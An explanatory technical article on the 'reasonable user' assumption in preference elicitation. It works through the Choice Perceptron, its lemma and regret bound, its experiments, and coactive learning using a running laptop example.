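# The "reasonable user" assumption in learning preferences from choices

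## What does it mean to call a user reasonable?

The reasonable user assumption is, loosely, that a person choosing from any set of options is more likely to pick one that is better for them than one that is worse. It comes from preference elicitation, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs ask people questions to learn what they want. Researchers who make the assumption can prove that a program's recommendations improve even though the person answering makes mistakes.

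Suppose a shopper is choosing between three laptops. Laptop A has a long-lasting battery and a good screen, B has the same battery but a dull screen, and C has the good screen but a short battery life. A good battery is worth 2 points to her and a good screen is worth 1. If she faced this choice many times, she would pick A half the time, B three times in ten and C one time in five.

| Laptop | Good battery (2 points) | Good screen (1 point) | True utility | Chance that she picks it |
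|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | yes | no | 2 | 0.3 |
| C | no | yes | 1 | 0.2 |

A utility is a number that measures how good an option is for someone. True utility, written u*, is an option's actual utility to the shopper, whether or not she could state it. Each laptop y has a list of features φ(y), and the shopper has a list of weights w*, one per feature. True utility is linear in this example, so u*(y) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Laptop A's true utility is therefore 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The three laptops form the query set, the options that the program shows in one round, and k is the number of options in the set. The last column gives each laptop's choice probability, which is the chance that the shopper picks it from that particular set.

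The program records which laptops it showed and which one she took. It can't observe the utilities, weights or probabilities, but it has to estimate the weights well enough to recommend a laptop she will like. Estimating the weights is useful because they also apply to laptops she has never seen, and a shop that builds computers to order can offer thousands. Programs of this kind mostly collect choices because, as the survey *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018) points out, people are more confident saying that they prefer one configuration to another than saying by how much.

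### The definition

The same three researchers had already given the condition its name. For Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, a user is reasonable if, for any context and any query set, the choice probability is a "non-decreasing monotonic transformation of the true utility". In symbols, for all options y and y′ in the set:

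P(y) ≥ P(y′) if and only if u*(y) ≥ u*(y′)

The context is whatever the user brings to the round from outside. In one test problem, planning a holiday, the context was the list of cities the trip had to include.

The shopper passes the test for the set of three laptops because her choice probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fall in the same order as 3, 2 and 1. To be reasonable, she must also get the order right for A against B alone, for B against C alone, and for every other set the program might show her. Her probabilities can change from one set to the next. If the shop removes C, she may pick A over B 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

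The sentence and the formula don't quite match. Consider a shopper who always picks A, the best option. Her probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, which never fall as utility rises, so she is reasonable according to the sentence. The formula excludes her because B and C tie at zero, so P(C) ≥ P(B), which would require C to be at least as good as B when it is actually worse. Dragone and colleagues presumably meant the sentence, since it would be odd for a definition of reasonableness to exclude a shopper who is always right, and their proof needs only that a worse option is never likelier than a better one. This looser definition also admits someone who picks each option with probability one third, and whose choices therefore carry no information.

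### What the definition does not require

Other models of choice assume much more. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) describe the usual ones in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, and the shopper fits none of them.

In the noiseless model, the user always picks the best option, but the shopper picks A on only half her visits. In the constant noise model, the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability β, and the best of the k options with probability 1 − (k − 1)β. With β = 0.2, the three laptops would have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. But the shopper picks B more often than C, as most people probably would, because B is closer to A in value.

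The logistic model ties the error rate to the size of the utility gap through a particular formula. For two options it is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u*(y) − u*(y′))))

For larger sets it becomes the Plackett–Luce model, where the sum runs over every option z in the query set:

P(y) = exp(λu*(y)) / Σ exp(λu*(z))

The number λ sets how closely choices follow utility. At λ = 0 the user picks at random, and as λ grows she gets closer to always picking the option with the highest utility. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that, when choosing between two options, the user picks the worse one a little over a quarter of the time if their utilities differ by 1/λ, and less than 1 per cent of the time if they differ by 5/λ.

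At λ = 1 the Plackett–Luce formula gives the laptops probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No λ produces the shopper's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly, because the formula multiplies the probability by the same factor for each extra point of utility, and her factors are 1.5 (from C to B) and 1.67 (from B to A). Setting λ to 0.5 comes close, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so a program that relied on the formula would work almost as well for this shopper. Under the weaker assumption, nobody has to know beforehand whether the formula fits, because the program needs no value for λ and works even if no λ describes the shopper's choices.

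Dragone and colleagues observe that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both imply their condition, as does the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with one derived from bell-shaped errors. The condition is strictly weaker than any of these models, but the experiments don't include users who meet only the weaker condition, so the case for it rests on the proof. They tested their program only on simulated users, whose picks they generated from the Plackett–Luce formula with λ = 1. In two of the three tasks they also drew the users' weights from ranges such as 1 to 100, where a gap of five points already pushes the error rate for a pair below 1 per cent, so many of the simulated choices must have been close to flawless.

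### The user and the learner

Reasonableness is a property of the user, but it is easy to confuse with a result about the learner, the program that estimates the weights. After each pick, Dragone and colleagues' learner, the Choice Perceptron, shifts its estimate towards the features of the chosen option and away from the average features of the options left behind. They prove in a separate lemma that if the user is reasonable, this shift is on average never in the wrong direction, measured by true utility.

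A user can be reasonable and still give answers that some learners can't use. Some older programs keep a list of every utility function that agrees with all the user's picks, and remove any that the latest pick contradicts. This works very well for a user who always picks the best option. But the shopper in the example chooses C on one visit in five, so her picks eventually contradict each other and the list becomes empty. This happens without any change in her, because the method can't handle inconsistent answers.

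An unreasonable user can also help the learner. A second shopper has the same true utilities but picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. She is not reasonable, because she picks B less often than C even though B is better. Yet the laptop she picks is worth 2.2 points on average, against 2 for a random pick, and that is enough to move the Choice Perceptron's estimate toward her true weights on average. If the program shows her only B and C and she still favours C, each round moves the estimate, on average, away from her true weights. Reasonableness is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the learner to benefit on any single set, and the lemma is useful because it covers every set.

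### Noise and systematic misjudgment

The source of a shopper's mistakes determines whether they do lasting damage. We can separate true utility from judged utility, which is how good an option seems to her when she chooses.

Suppose a shopper is tired on Monday, skims the label on laptop A and chooses B. On Tuesday she reads the label properly and chooses A. This kind of error is called noise. It varies from choice to choice, but the better option remains the more likely pick. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015), an earlier elicitation paper, models noise in a standard way. It adds an independent random error, drawn from the same bell curve every time, to the true utility of each option, and the user picks the option with the larger total. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a shopper who compares A with B picks A about 76 per cent of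 the time. Larger errors bring that figure closer to 50 per cent but never below it.

Suppose instead that the screen impresses her in the brightly lit shop, where the laptops are all plugged in, and the battery only starts to annoy her two weeks later. She judges the screen to be worth 2 points and the battery 1, the reverse of their true values. The judged utilities of A, B and C are then 3, 1 and 2, so she will tend to prefer C to B on every visit. This is systematic misjudgment, which is error that repeats in the same direction, so that a worse option can be the likelier pick. It would produce exactly the second shopper's 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. More visits don't help, because the errors don't average out. A program that records only her picks can't tell her from a reasonable shopper who loves good screens.

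Random errors can still do harm if they don't come from the same bell curve for every option. Say the shop has two familiar laptops worth 3 points each, which she judges accurately, and one from an unknown brand worth 2.9, which she judges with an error that averages zero but has a standard deviation of 2. The unknown laptop looks best to her on about 48 per cent of visits, and each familiar one looks best on about 26 per cent. Her most likely pick is therefore the worst of the three, so she isn't reasonable on that set, and her mistakes don't count as noise in the sense above.

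Dragone and colleagues work with a single utility function, fixed and never observed, and have no separate symbol for judged utility, so their assumption doesn't cover a user who systematically misjudges. The fixed function is itself a substantial assumption, since without it there is no ranking for the choices to agree with. Dragone, Teso and Passerini acknowledge in their 2018 survey that people are unaware of most of their own criteria and discover them while browsing, and Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge evidence from behavioural economics that people often construct preferences while deciding. Economists have begun to treat the existence of a stable preference as an open hypothesis. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models a person's choices and stated valuations as two noisy measurements of one stable preference, and then tests whether that preference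 exists.

### The same idea under other names

The term "reasonable user" is specific to this line of research on preference elicitation, but the idea is more widespread. Viappiani and Boutilier call nearly the same condition "preference bias" and list it among the reasonable requirements on any model of how users respond. They count the noiseless model as satisfying it, even though that model ties all the losing options at zero probability, which gives some support to reading the definition loosely.

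Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that when people compare two answers from a language model, their chance of choosing correctly lies between one half and 1 and rises with the utility gap. This is a stronger condition than reasonableness, which does not require fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. The paper calls the annotators' error "bias", but it is noise, because the derivation of the Bradley–Terry model draws it at random from a fixed distribution. In economics, *Recovering utility* (2023) has the version of reasonableness for pairs, in which a person picks the preferred option with probability above one half.

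## Why do a reasonable user's noisy choices help the learner?

One pick from a reasonable user can move the learner's estimate in the wrong direction. The shopper in the laptop example picks C, the worst of the three, on one visit in five, and a learner that used only that pick would estimate that batteries don't matter to her. Her picks still help because the learner adds them all up, and her good picks outweigh her bad ones. Dragone and colleagues proved this for the Choice Perceptron and used it to prove a limit on how poor the program's suggestions can be on average.

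### One round of the Choice Perceptron

The program keeps a list of estimated weights, w, which starts at zero for every feature. In each round it receives the context, uses w to select k options, shows them, and records which one the user picks. It then computes a list of numbers called Δ, which is the features of the pick minus the average features of the k − 1 options she rejected. Finally it multiplies Δ by a fixed positive number η, the step size, and adds the result to the estimate:

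w ← w + ηΔ

The update uses no choice probabilities and no model of the user's errors. It extends the Preference Perceptron, a rule for comparing two options at a time that Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*.

If we write each laptop's features as (battery, screen), A is (1, 1), B is (1, 0) and C is (0, 1). The shopper's true weights are (2, 1). If she picks B, the rejected laptops A and C average (0.5, 1), so Δ is (1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (0.5, −1). The learner raises its estimate of the battery weight and lowers its estimate of the screen weight, even though she likes a good screen. The utility gain, u*(Δ), measures this step in true utility. It is the sum of each part of Δ times its true weight, which here is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

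| She picks | Δ (battery, screen) | Utility gain | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.2 |

The expected utility gain is the average of these gains, weighted by their probabilities: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 0.45. If the program showed her the same three laptops 100 times with a step size of 1, the gains would add up to 45 on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. The total could easily be negative after three or four rounds, but it would almost certainly be positive after 100, because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of rounds while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

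### Why the expected gain is never negative

For a reasonable user, the expected utility gain is at least zero in every round, whatever options the program shows (Lemma 1 in the paper).

The proof starts by rewriting the gain. True utility is linear, so the utility of the rejected options' average features is the same as the average of their utilities. Let ū be the average true utility of the whole set. The k utilities add up to kū, so the rejected ones add up to kū − u*(pick), and

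u*(Δ) = u*(pick) − (kū − u*(pick)) / (k − 1) = k/(k − 1) × (u*(pick) − ū)

Averaging over the user's possible picks gives

expected gain = k/(k − 1) × (expected utility of the pick − ū)

For the laptops this is 1.5 × (2.3 − 2) = 0.45, as before.

Now ū is also what someone would get on average by picking from the set at random. The lemma therefore holds if a reasonable user does at least as well as a random pick, and Chebyshev's sum inequality shows that she does. According to the inequality, if two lists of numbers are in the same order, the average of their products is at least the product of their averages. Take the choice probabilities as one list and the true utilities as the other. The probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/k, and the inequality becomes

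(1/k) × (expected utility of the pick) ≥ (1/k) × ū

Multiplying both sides by k finishes the proof.

It is easier to see what is going on by comparing the options two at a time. A little algebra turns the expected gain into

expected gain = 1/(k − 1) × the sum, over all pairs, of (P(y) − P(y′)) × (u*(y) − u*(y′))

If the user is reasonable, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no pair contributes a negative amount. Here are the contributions for the shopper and for two people who share her true utilities but choose differently.

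| Chances of picking A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Expected gain (half the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.45 |

The person in the middle row isn't reasonable, because she picks C far more often than B. The learner still gains slightly from her choices, because she ranks A correctly against both B and C. The person in the bottom row ranks every pair backwards. Someone who systematically misjudges laptops could choose this way, and each further round would then make the learner's estimate worse on average.

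The lemma requires only that the user does no worse than a random pick on each set the program shows. Reasonableness is still the more convenient assumption, because it concerns only the order of the options. A reasonable user does at least as well as a random pick, whatever the differences in value between the options. Whether the person in the middle row beats a random pick depends on how much the laptops are worth to her. If B were worth 2.9 points instead of 2, with A and C unchanged, her average pick would be worth 2.185 points, compared with 2.3 for a random one, and the gain would become negative.

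For a pair of options the two conditions are the same. Let p be the chance that she picks the better one and d the difference in true utility. Then

expected gain = (2p − 1) × d

The user's average contribution per round is at least zero exactly when p, the probability that the user chooses correctly, is at least one half. The learner can gain as much from a less reliable answer about a large difference as from a more reliable answer about a small one. A user who is right 51 per cent of the time about a difference of 10 points contributes 0.2 per round, and so does a user who is right 60 per cent of the time about a difference of 1 point.

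### What improves, exactly

The inner product of the estimate with the true weights, ⟨w*, w⟩, rises on average. It is the sum of each estimated weight multiplied by the matching true weight. The distance between the estimate and the true weights doesn't have to fall, so Dragone and colleagues' description of a positive utility gain as "a step towards a better approximation" of the true weights can mislead.

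To see why, expand the squared distance after one update:

‖w + ηΔ − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η⟨w*, Δ⟩ + 2η⟨w, Δ⟩ + η²‖Δ‖²

The lemma concerns only the term −2η⟨w*, Δ⟩, which is minus twice the step size times the utility gain and so reduces the squared distance on average. The term 2η⟨w, Δ⟩ is positive whenever the pick agrees with the program's current estimate, and η²‖Δ‖² is never negative. Together, these two terms can outweigh the gain. In the shopper's first round, the estimate is zero and ‖Δ‖² averages 0.875. With a step size of 1, the squared distance falls on average only from 5 to 4.975. With a step size of 2, it rises to 6.7.

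If the estimate were already perfect (w = w*), the two middle terms would cancel, leaving η²‖Δ‖², so every pick, including the best one, would move the estimate away from w*.

This is less damaging than it sounds because a recommendation depends only on the direction of the weights, so (2, 1) and (20, 10) rank every pair of laptops identically. But the lemma doesn't guarantee the right direction either. Averaging Δ over the shopper's picks gives (0.20, 0.05). If the program showed her the same three laptops for ever, it would learn to value a good battery four times as much as a good screen, when she values it only twice as much. It would still rank A, B and C correctly. But if the shop then stocked a laptop with a short battery life and a superb screen, (0, 3) on the same scale, she would prefer it to B by 3 points to 2, while the program would recommend B. Although every round had a positive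 expected gain, the program would have reached a wrong answer that it could correct only by asking about other laptops.

A different update avoids overshooting by taking smaller steps when the pick was already likely under the current estimate. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) choose the weights that make the recorded picks most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. For a pair, their update uses the same Δ as the Choice Perceptron but multiplies it by the probability that the current estimate gave to the rejected option. Suppose the estimate gave the shopper a 2 per cent chance of taking B over A. The step is then 2 per cent of its full size if she takes A and 98 per cent if she takes B.

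For a user who really follows the Bradley–Terry model (with λ = 1), these steps cancel on average once the weights are right. However, Lemma 1 fails for this update. If q is the predicted chance that she picks the better option, the expected gain is (p − q) × d, which is negative if the program predicts that she will be right 90 per cent of the time and she is right 60 per cent of the time. The negative step is then a sensible correction to an overconfident prediction. A learner can therefore move "backwards" by the lemma's measure and still be learning properly, provided that it predicts choices with the right formula. The Choice Perceptron doesn't need the formula, but its steps are cruder and don't cancel on average even when the weights are right.

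### From single steps to a bound on regret

A shopper cares whether the program suggests good laptops, and the inner product is only a means to that. Dragone and colleagues measure a round's quality by its regret, which is the true utility of the best of all available products minus the true utility of the best option in the query set. A round has zero regret if the set contains the best product, even if the user picks something else.

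Theorem 2 limits the average regret over T rounds. For a reasonable user,

expected average regret ≤ ‖w*‖ × √(2β/η + 4R²) / (α√T) + 2R‖w*‖ × M/T

Here ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight list, which is √5 for the shopper, and R is the greatest length any product's feature list can have. The constants α, β and M depend on the user and how the program selects its queries.

The proof bounds the inner product of the true weights and the estimate from below and above. The inner product must grow whenever the program's suggestions are poor, because α guarantees a minimum gain in proportion to how poor they are. But it can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The true weights have a fixed length, and if β stays bounded, the estimate's length grows no faster than √T. So the total regret can't grow faster than √T either, and the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof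 uses reasonableness only through Lemma 1, so the theorem also covers an unreasonable user who never does worse than a random pick on the sets she sees.

**The constant α** measures how much the learner gains in a round compared with how bad the options were. Dragone and colleagues adapted it from the α-informative feedback of Shivaswamy and Joachims. In every round with any expected gain, that gain must be at least α times the gap between the best product available and the worst option in the set. (Dragone and colleagues call α the smallest such constant, but they must mean the largest, since anything smaller also satisfies the inequality.) If A is the best laptop in the shop, the worst option in the set falls 2 points short of it, and the expected gain of 0.45 gives α = 0.45/2 = 0.225 for this set.

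α is tiny for a nearly random user. Suppose someone picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. She is reasonable on the looser reading of the definition, and her expected gain is 0.015, so α is 0.0075. In the best case, where β and M are both zero, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only when T exceeds 1/α². That takes about 20 rounds for the original shopper and almost 18,000 for the nearly random one, and until then the bound gives no information. Getting the bound down to half a point would take about 3,200 rounds for the original shopper and 2.8 million for the nearly random one. Even 3,200 rounds is far too many for someone buying a laptop. The theorem is useful for showing that regret must eventually fall for a very wide class of users, but it doesn't predict how many questions a program will need.

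An accurate user can have a small α too. If a pair contains the best product available, α for that pair is 2p − 1, her edge over a coin toss. Under the Bradley–Terry model with λ = 1, a difference of 1 point gives an edge of 0.46 and a difference of 0.1 gives an edge of 0.05. As the program improves and shows her options that are closer in value, her answers get closer to coin tosses and α shrinks. A shop with a fixed list of laptops has a smallest difference, which limits how far α can fall. But Dragone and colleagues also designed the program for products with continuous features, such as a price or a number of hours, and these can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The rate of 1/√T holds only if α stays above some fixed positive level as T grows, and the theorem doesn't show that it does for such products.

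The general definition of α does include an error term, called slack, which lets the analysis set a round aside by adding that round's regret to the bound. A few unlucky query sets therefore needn't ruin the bound. Slack doesn't help with the nearly random user, since every round with her is bad.

The constant β is an upper limit on the average of ⟨w, Δ⟩, the gain as scored by the program's own estimate. The average is large when the user's choices keep confirming that estimate and negative when they contradict it, which is when the program learns most. Dragone and colleagues took the idea from *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (Raman, Joachims, Shivaswamy and colleagues, 2013), which found that learners of this kind can be unstable when feedback is noisy and biased.

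The shop that always shows the same three laptops illustrates why β matters. The estimate grows steadily in the direction (0.20, 0.05), her picks agree with it more and more strongly, and the average of ⟨w, Δ⟩ grows in proportion to T. The bound then has √T in both its numerator and its denominator, so it never shrinks. This problem is visible in β but not in α, because her expected gain is positive in every round.

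M is the number of rounds in which the expected gain is zero. By the pairwise formula, the expected gain from a reasonable user's choice is zero only if all the options in the set are equally good or she is equally likely to pick each of them. M should therefore be small for most people. Dragone and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a rougher argument about the angle between the estimate and the true weights. If a user always picks at random, M equals T, and the last term of the bound alone is as large as the largest possible regret.

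### Choosing what to show

The program can't control the user's accuracy, but it can choose which options to show her. To make α large, it should show options that are far apart, because a reasonable user is more likely to pick well when the differences are large, and each pick then moves the estimate further. To keep β small, it should show options that the current estimate rates about equally, so that ⟨w, Δ⟩ is near zero whichever one she picks. These aims conflict, since options that are far apart usually get different ratings.

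Dragone and colleagues settle the conflict with a weighted sum. One option in the set is always the product that the current estimate rates highest. The program selects the others to maximise

γ × (their distance from the top-rated option) + (1 − γ) × (their estimated utility)

where distance means the sum of the differences in each feature. The setting γ is 1/t in round t. In the first round only distance counts, and by the tenth round it has a weight of 0.1. Early questions explore, and later ones compare products that all look good.

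We can add a fourth laptop, D, with a short battery life and a dull screen, and assume the estimate is (0.5, 0.5) after the shopper's first pick. A then has the highest estimated utility, 1. In round 2, with γ at 0.5, D scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and B scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the program asks her to choose between A and D. If the estimate stayed the same until round 4, D would score 0.5 and B 0.625, so the program would ask her to choose between A and B (or A and C, since C ties with B).

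Neither question is very good, because A has everything that B, C and D have. A shopper who wants good batteries and screens and never makes mistakes would always choose A, so her answers would never reveal which feature matters more to her. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, had this problem when they used the Choice Perceptron to learn which explanations of a Sudoku move people find easiest to follow. After a few rounds, the second option was often just the runner-up under the current estimate, and often no better than the top option on any feature. They added a rule that the second option must beat the first on at least one feature, which reduced regret in seven of the eight set-ups they tried with simulated users. The theorem does not exclude such questions, because a choice between A and D has a large expected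 gain and so counts in favour of α, even though the answer is predictable.

### The original experiments

For each experiment, Dragone and colleagues randomly sampled twenty simulated Plackett–Luce users and kept them fixed. The users' true weights came from either a uniform or a normal distribution. The main method they compared against was SetMargin, which Teso, Passerini and Viappiani had built for the same kind of task in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016). SetMargin learns several candidate lists of weights at once, keeping them consistent with the user's answers and as different from one another as possible.

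The first task used artificial products with four attributes and four possible values for each, which makes 256 products and 16 yes-or-no features. Each run lasted until the regret reached zero or 25 rounds had passed. With pairs of options, the Choice Perceptron did better than SetMargin. It was also compared with two Bayesian methods by Viappiani and Boutilier, which track a probability distribution over the user's possible weights and need far more computing time. The paper's ranking places the Choice Perceptron both above and below the same Bayesian method, so one of the names must be a mistake, but it is unclear from the text alone which one. With four options per set, the Choice Perceptron and SetMargin needed about the same number of rounds, but the Choice Perceptron ran much faster.

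These users hardly ever made mistakes, because most pairs of products differed in value by more than 5 points, and errors almost disappear beyond that gap. Among pairs that differ in all four attributes, about 95 per cent are that far apart for uniform users and about 83 per cent for normal ones, whose weights averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 8.3. Mistakes would become more common in later rounds, when the program shows products of similar value, but they would then matter little. The experiment therefore shows that the program works for people who are nearly always right when the choice matters, and who are much less noisy than the users in the theorem.

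In the second task, the program had to configure a computer, choosing among thousands of valid combinations described by seven components and a price. The users came from the same distributions as before. For uniform users, the Choice Perceptron consistently beat SetMargin, and it did as well with two options per set as SetMargin did with three. For normal users with two options per set, SetMargin caught up after about 80 rounds. The researchers were surprised that going from two options to three improved the Choice Perceptron but made SetMargin worse.

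The third task was to plan a trip through ten cities, with 127 features including the days spent in each place, the activities on offer and the cost. In every round the user named two or three cities that the trip had to include. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The weights came from a standard normal distribution or from the range −1 to 1, so these users probably made real mistakes more often, although the size of the utility differences also depends on the features. This makes the trip task the most relevant of the three for the claim about noise, but only the Choice Perceptron ran on it, because SetMargin would have needed about 300 yes-or-no variables to represent a trip, too many to solve for while a user waits.

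The effect of query set size is also clearest for the trips. Three options per set gave much lower average regret than two. Four did better than three for about 40 rounds and then considerably worse. Dragone and colleagues suspect that the later results were worse because they had limited the selection of each query to 20 seconds, and finding four good trips is harder than finding three. But raising the limit to 60 seconds didn't improve the results, so either the selection needs much more time or something else went wrong. Their rule of thumb is to show four or five options for simple products and two or three for complex ones. They add that complex products are also harder for people to compare. The simulated users didn't have this difficulty, because the formula makes them no more careless with long descriptions than with short ones.

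Two differences make these experiments a less direct test of the theorem. The theorem assumes a constant step size, but from the third round on, the program in the experiments chose whichever of seven step sizes between 0.1 and 10 best predicted the answers so far. The theorem is also about expected regret, while the experiments report results for the median user, which would be the same even if a quarter of the users got terrible recommendations.

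### How the program has done since

Defresne and colleagues rebuilt the Choice Perceptron and SetMargin to compare them with their own method, which combines the Bradley–Terry update with a new way of selecting queries. Their method prepares thousands of candidate products in advance, then picks pairs that look good and on which its 25 differently initialised copies of the weights disagree. They asked each of 20 simulated users 100 questions, with two options per question. These are the results for configuring a computer. Regret is a percentage of the best achievable utility, and a user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the final recommendation and the true best product.

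| Method | Final regret | Questions to reach 10% regret | Satisfied users | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% | 348 s |
| Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% | 64 s |
| Defresne and colleagues | 2.2% | 50 | 80% | 4 s |

The Choice Perceptron reached an acceptable recommendation sooner than SetMargin, but SetMargin did better by the end. This roughly fits the original result for normal users, where SetMargin had caught up by round 80. The comparison is a little unfair to the Choice Perceptron because Defresne and colleagues left out its step-size tuning.

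They also changed the update while keeping the Choice Perceptron's own way of selecting queries, which isolates the effect of the smaller steps, and the results were mixed. In a delivery-routing task with ten stops, the Bradley–Terry update cut regret from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent, and the program reached 10 per cent regret after 39 questions instead of 66. In the computer task, regret rose from 6.6 to 8.2 per cent, and the program needed 90 questions instead of 51. With the new query selection, the smaller steps reduced regret in both tasks. The simulated users answered according to a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also allows "no preference", so the Bradley–Terry update had the right formula for them. Real shoppers may not answer this way, and the perceptron's full-size steps might compare better with users who are reasonable in some other way.

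Foschini and colleagues simulated users who gave a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, however different the options were, reasoning that real people make mistakes even on easy questions. Such users are still reasonable, since they are more likely to pick the better option. The Choice Perceptron did badly with them. On a scale where lower is better, the Sudoku explanations it selected scored on average three times as high as the best ones, while those selected by the researchers' improved version of the program scored 1.4 times as high. Noise wasn't the only reason, because the features varied greatly in scale and the improved version also rescaled them.

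They then tested both programs on 30 people. For each program, participants answered up to 50 questions about which of two explanations they preferred. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, participants compared the explanation the program had learned to select with the shortest one available. After 10 questions, they preferred the Choice Perceptron's explanation 16 per cent of the time and the shortest one 63 per cent of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. After 30 questions, they preferred the Choice Perceptron's explanation more often, by 45 per cent to 33, but after 50 they preferred the shortest one slightly more often, by 43 per cent to 39. They preferred the improved version's explanation 71 per cent of the time after 30 questions and 73 per cent after 50.

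Foschini and colleagues think the Choice Perceptron overfitted, probably because it spent its later questions on options it already rated highly. This would be the weakness that β measures, but the participants differed so much from one another that a drop of six points could also be chance. Either way, recommendations can stop improving even when the expected gain is positive in every round. The study can't show whether the participants were reasonable, because neither the researchers nor the program could observe their true utilities.

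## What if the user corrects a suggestion instead of choosing from a list?

Many programs make a single suggestion. A translation program produces one translation and the reader fixes some of the words, or a film service recommends one film and the customer browses and rents another. The reader's version is rarely the best possible translation, but it is probably better than the program's, and the program can learn from the difference. Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed a model of this kind of learning in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011). They named it coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), and *Coactive Learning* (2015) gives their fullest account.

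In each round, the program proposes an option y and the user returns an option ȳ. Shivaswamy and Joachims imagine a user who looks through some of the available options and returns the best one she finds, which may not be the best overall, y*. With only one suggestion per round, the regret is u*(y*) − u*(y).

### How good does a correction have to be?

The simplest condition is that every correction closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the suggestion and the best option. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly α-informative if, for some α above 0 and no greater than 1,

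u*(ȳ) − u*(y) ≥ α × (u*(y*) − u*(y))

Suppose the shop suggests laptop C, worth 1 point to the shopper, when it also stocks A, worth 3. If she asks for B instead, worth 2, she gains 1 of the 2 points she could have gained, so the round meets the condition for any α up to 0.5.

People sometimes make a suggestion worse, so the second definition adds an error term, the slack ξ:

u*(ȳ) − u*(y) = α × (u*(y*) − u*(y)) − ξ

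If the shopper swaps C for D, which is worth nothing to her, she loses 1. With α at 0.5 she should have gained 1, so the slack ξ is 2. If she swaps C for A, she gains 2 when 1 was enough, so the slack is −1. Every possible correction fits this equation with some value of ξ, so the equation places no restriction on the user unless we also assume that the slack is small.

The third definition, expected α-informative feedback, concerns the average over all the corrections she might make to a given suggestion:

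E[u*(ȳ)] − u*(y) = α × (u*(y*) − u*(y)) − ξ̄

Under all of these definitions, α and the slack appear only in the analysis, so the program doesn't need to know them. The Choice Perceptron's α is adapted from this one.

### The Preference Perceptron

The Preference Perceptron always suggests the option with the highest estimated utility. When the correction arrives, the program adds the features of the correction to its estimate and subtracts those of the suggestion:

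w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

Here is how it might go with the four laptops, whose features are (battery, screen). All the options tie in round 1, and A and B tie in round 3. In both cases the program happens to suggest a worse one.

| Round | Suggestion | She returns | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (0, 1) | B (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | B (1, 0) | A (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | B (1, 0) | A (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
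| 4 | A (1, 1) | A (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

From round 4 on, she accepts the suggestion, so the two feature lists cancel and the estimate stops changing. The estimate still doesn't reflect that she values a battery twice as much as a screen, but that matters only if A sells out.

For any α, the average regret over T rounds obeys

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) × Σξ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

where Σξ is the total slack, and R and ‖w*‖ mean the same as in the Choice Perceptron's bound. The proof is a simpler version of the one for that bound, and the idea is that nobody can go on making large improvements to the program's suggestions for ever.

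The first step limits the length of the estimate. Write Δ for φ(ȳ) − φ(y). After an update, the squared length is

‖w + Δ‖² = ‖w‖² + 2⟨w, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

The program suggested the option with the highest estimated utility, so ȳ scores no higher and the middle term can't be positive. The last term is at most 4R², since neither feature list is longer than R. After T rounds, the squared length is therefore at most 4R²T, and the length is at most 2R√T.

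The second step tracks the inner product of the true weights and the estimate, ⟨w*, w⟩. Each update adds the user's improvement, u*(ȳ) − u*(y), to this product, so after T rounds it equals her total improvement. In the table, she improved the suggestion by 1 point three times, and the inner product of (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 3.

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

total improvement ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

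Finally, summing the definition of slack over all rounds gives α × total regret = total improvement + total slack. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

Corrections need no equivalent of the Choice Perceptron's β, because the corrected item can at most tie with the original suggestion under the current estimate. The proof also works if the context is different in every round, as with a search engine that rarely receives the same query twice.

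The bound is loose in easy cases. In the table, total regret is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, so average regret falls to half a point by round 8. With α at 0.5 and no slack, the bound guarantees this only after 640 rounds.

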